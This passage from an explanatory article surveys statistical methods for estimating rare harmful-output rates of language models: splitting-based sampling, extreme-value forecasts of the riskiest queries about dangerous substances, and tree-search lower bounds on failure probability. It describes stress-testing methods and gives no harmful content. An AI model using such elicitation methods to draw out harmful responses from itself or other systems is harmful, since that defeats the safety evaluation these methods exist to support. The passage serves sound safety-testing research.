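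In four cases with higher rates, Eshra and colleagues compared the average of five runs with plain sampling, and each average was within the 95% interval from plain sampling. They make no claim about accuracy at much lower rates. They also warn that tied scores can bias the result. For example, if 150 of 1,000 responses reach a level because many have the same length, but the method counts that fraction as 0.1 instead of 0.15, the estimate will be a third too low.

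A larger uncertainty is which prompts the estimate describes. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 produced over-long responses to 54.5% of prompts when its own vocabulary was the surrogate, but to only 0.93% when the surrogate was a small Qwen model. Both figures are valid, because the two surrogates define different distributions of prompts. Eshra and colleagues say their estimates are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but don't predict how often users will see such responses.

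Liu and colleagues apply splitting to unfinished responses to a single prompt. Their method starts many responses at once and gives each an equal share of the total probability. At regular checkpoints it groups similar responses, copies some of those in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones. It then divides each group's total probability equally among the responses left in it. The tester adds up the final shares of the harmful responses to get the estimate. All the text comes from the original model, so the estimate is correct on average however the method forms the groups. This is also why the method still worked after the definition of toxicity widened. With the widest definition, the versions that used the model's internal activity to form groups gave estimates within about 2% of the reference rate.

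A method that is correct on average can still be inaccurate in a single run. For one story prompt with a toxicity rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, each run used 14,336 samples. Plain sampling would return zero in about 84% of runs, compared with 3% for one of the best versions of the new method. But the new method's estimates had a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger than the rate. It needed about half as many samples as plain sampling for the same accuracy. When the method grouped the responses at random, 91% of runs returned zero.

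### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Some failures come from queries so unusual that a test is unlikely to include any. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the risk of such queries from the riskiest ones in a smaller test. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces the harmful behaviour. Even if a test shows no harmful responses, some of its queries will have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the highest values help estimate how high the probabilities would go in a larger set of queries.

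They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line,

ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues forecast the riskiest of n queries by extending the line to the point where the share is 1/n and converting the score there back into a probability. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of that maximum approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume it approaches the Gumbel distribution, for which the relationship is approximately a straight line at high scores.

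Suppose the fitted line puts the elicitation probability at 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest query in 100 and at 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest in 1,000. The tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent from −6 to −4, or by a third. Because the line is straight, each further tenfold increase shrinks the exponent by a third of its current size. The forecast is therefore 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, for the riskiest query in 10,000, and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%, for the riskiest in 100,000.

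Jones and colleagues tested this with machine-written queries about 19 dangerous substances. In most tests, the elicitation probability was the model's probability of producing one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from its token probabilities without sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

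Across all the forecasts, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% figure covers the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The method also needs at least ten queries with measurable elicitation probabilities, which can be hard to get by sampling. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues drew 100 responses per query and counted those that contained a key piece of harmful information. When fewer than ten queries produced any such responses, they drew 500 per query. The forecasts were still accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. The experiment covered only substances for which the first 100 queries all had elicitation probabilities below 50%. Importance sampling could estimate the smaller probabilities with fewer samples.

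The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test and that the line stays straight beyond the data. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses a different trick that works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no such queries, so the line describes only ordinary queries. Yet 100,000 later queries have an 86% chance of including at least one. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of query, and their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. A service that handles billions of queries would need a much longer extrapolation.

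### Lower bounds that need no confidence level

After a test with no errors, the lower limit on the failure rate is zero. For a language model, a tester can sometimes calculate a higher limit, because the model assigns an exact probability to every response. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats all possible responses to a prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities on the path to it.

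Suppose a search finds a harmful beginning whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.5. The model writes it with probability 0.0001, the product of these. If the search finds another harmful beginning, on a separate branch, with probability 0.00003, the total failure rate is at least 0.00013. Branches the search hasn't explored can only add to this, so the bound holds with certainty, while a 95% confidence bound can be wrong in up to 5% of tests.

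The tree is too large to explore fully, so the search favours branches that are fairly probable and on which the model's internal activity resembles its activity on harmful responses. If the search is guided poorly, the bound will be lower but still valid. Nazeri and colleagues compared the search with plain sampling, letting each method generate about 1,000 tokens. The results below are for a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens), with the model choosing among the ten most likely tokens at each step.

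| Model and type of request | Upper limit from plain sampling | Proved lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, dangerous chemicals | 26% | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, dangerous chemicals | 5.2% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, computer intrusion | 9.2% | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, robbery | 10% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

Plain sampling found no harmful responses in any of these cases, so its lower limits were all zero. Its upper limits were high because 1,000 tokens are enough for only a few complete responses, about a dozen for Phi-4.

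The tiny value for Phi-4 is a lower bound on its failure rate, not an estimate of it. It proves that harmful responses are possible, but the true rate could be a billion times as high if the search missed the branches that contribute most to it. More searching can raise the bound, but it can't show that the rate is low.

The proof also covers only one prompt, one set of sampling settings and one definition of harm. At a temperature of 0.4, the bound for Phi-4 falls to 3.6 × 10⁻³⁴. In three of the four experiments, a response counted as harmful if it contained any term from a short list, so a refusal that mentioned one of those terms would count too. The method also assumes that a response that begins harmfully is harmful whatever follows. This is true with a word list, but a judge that reads the whole response might not classify it as harmful if the model later corrects itself.
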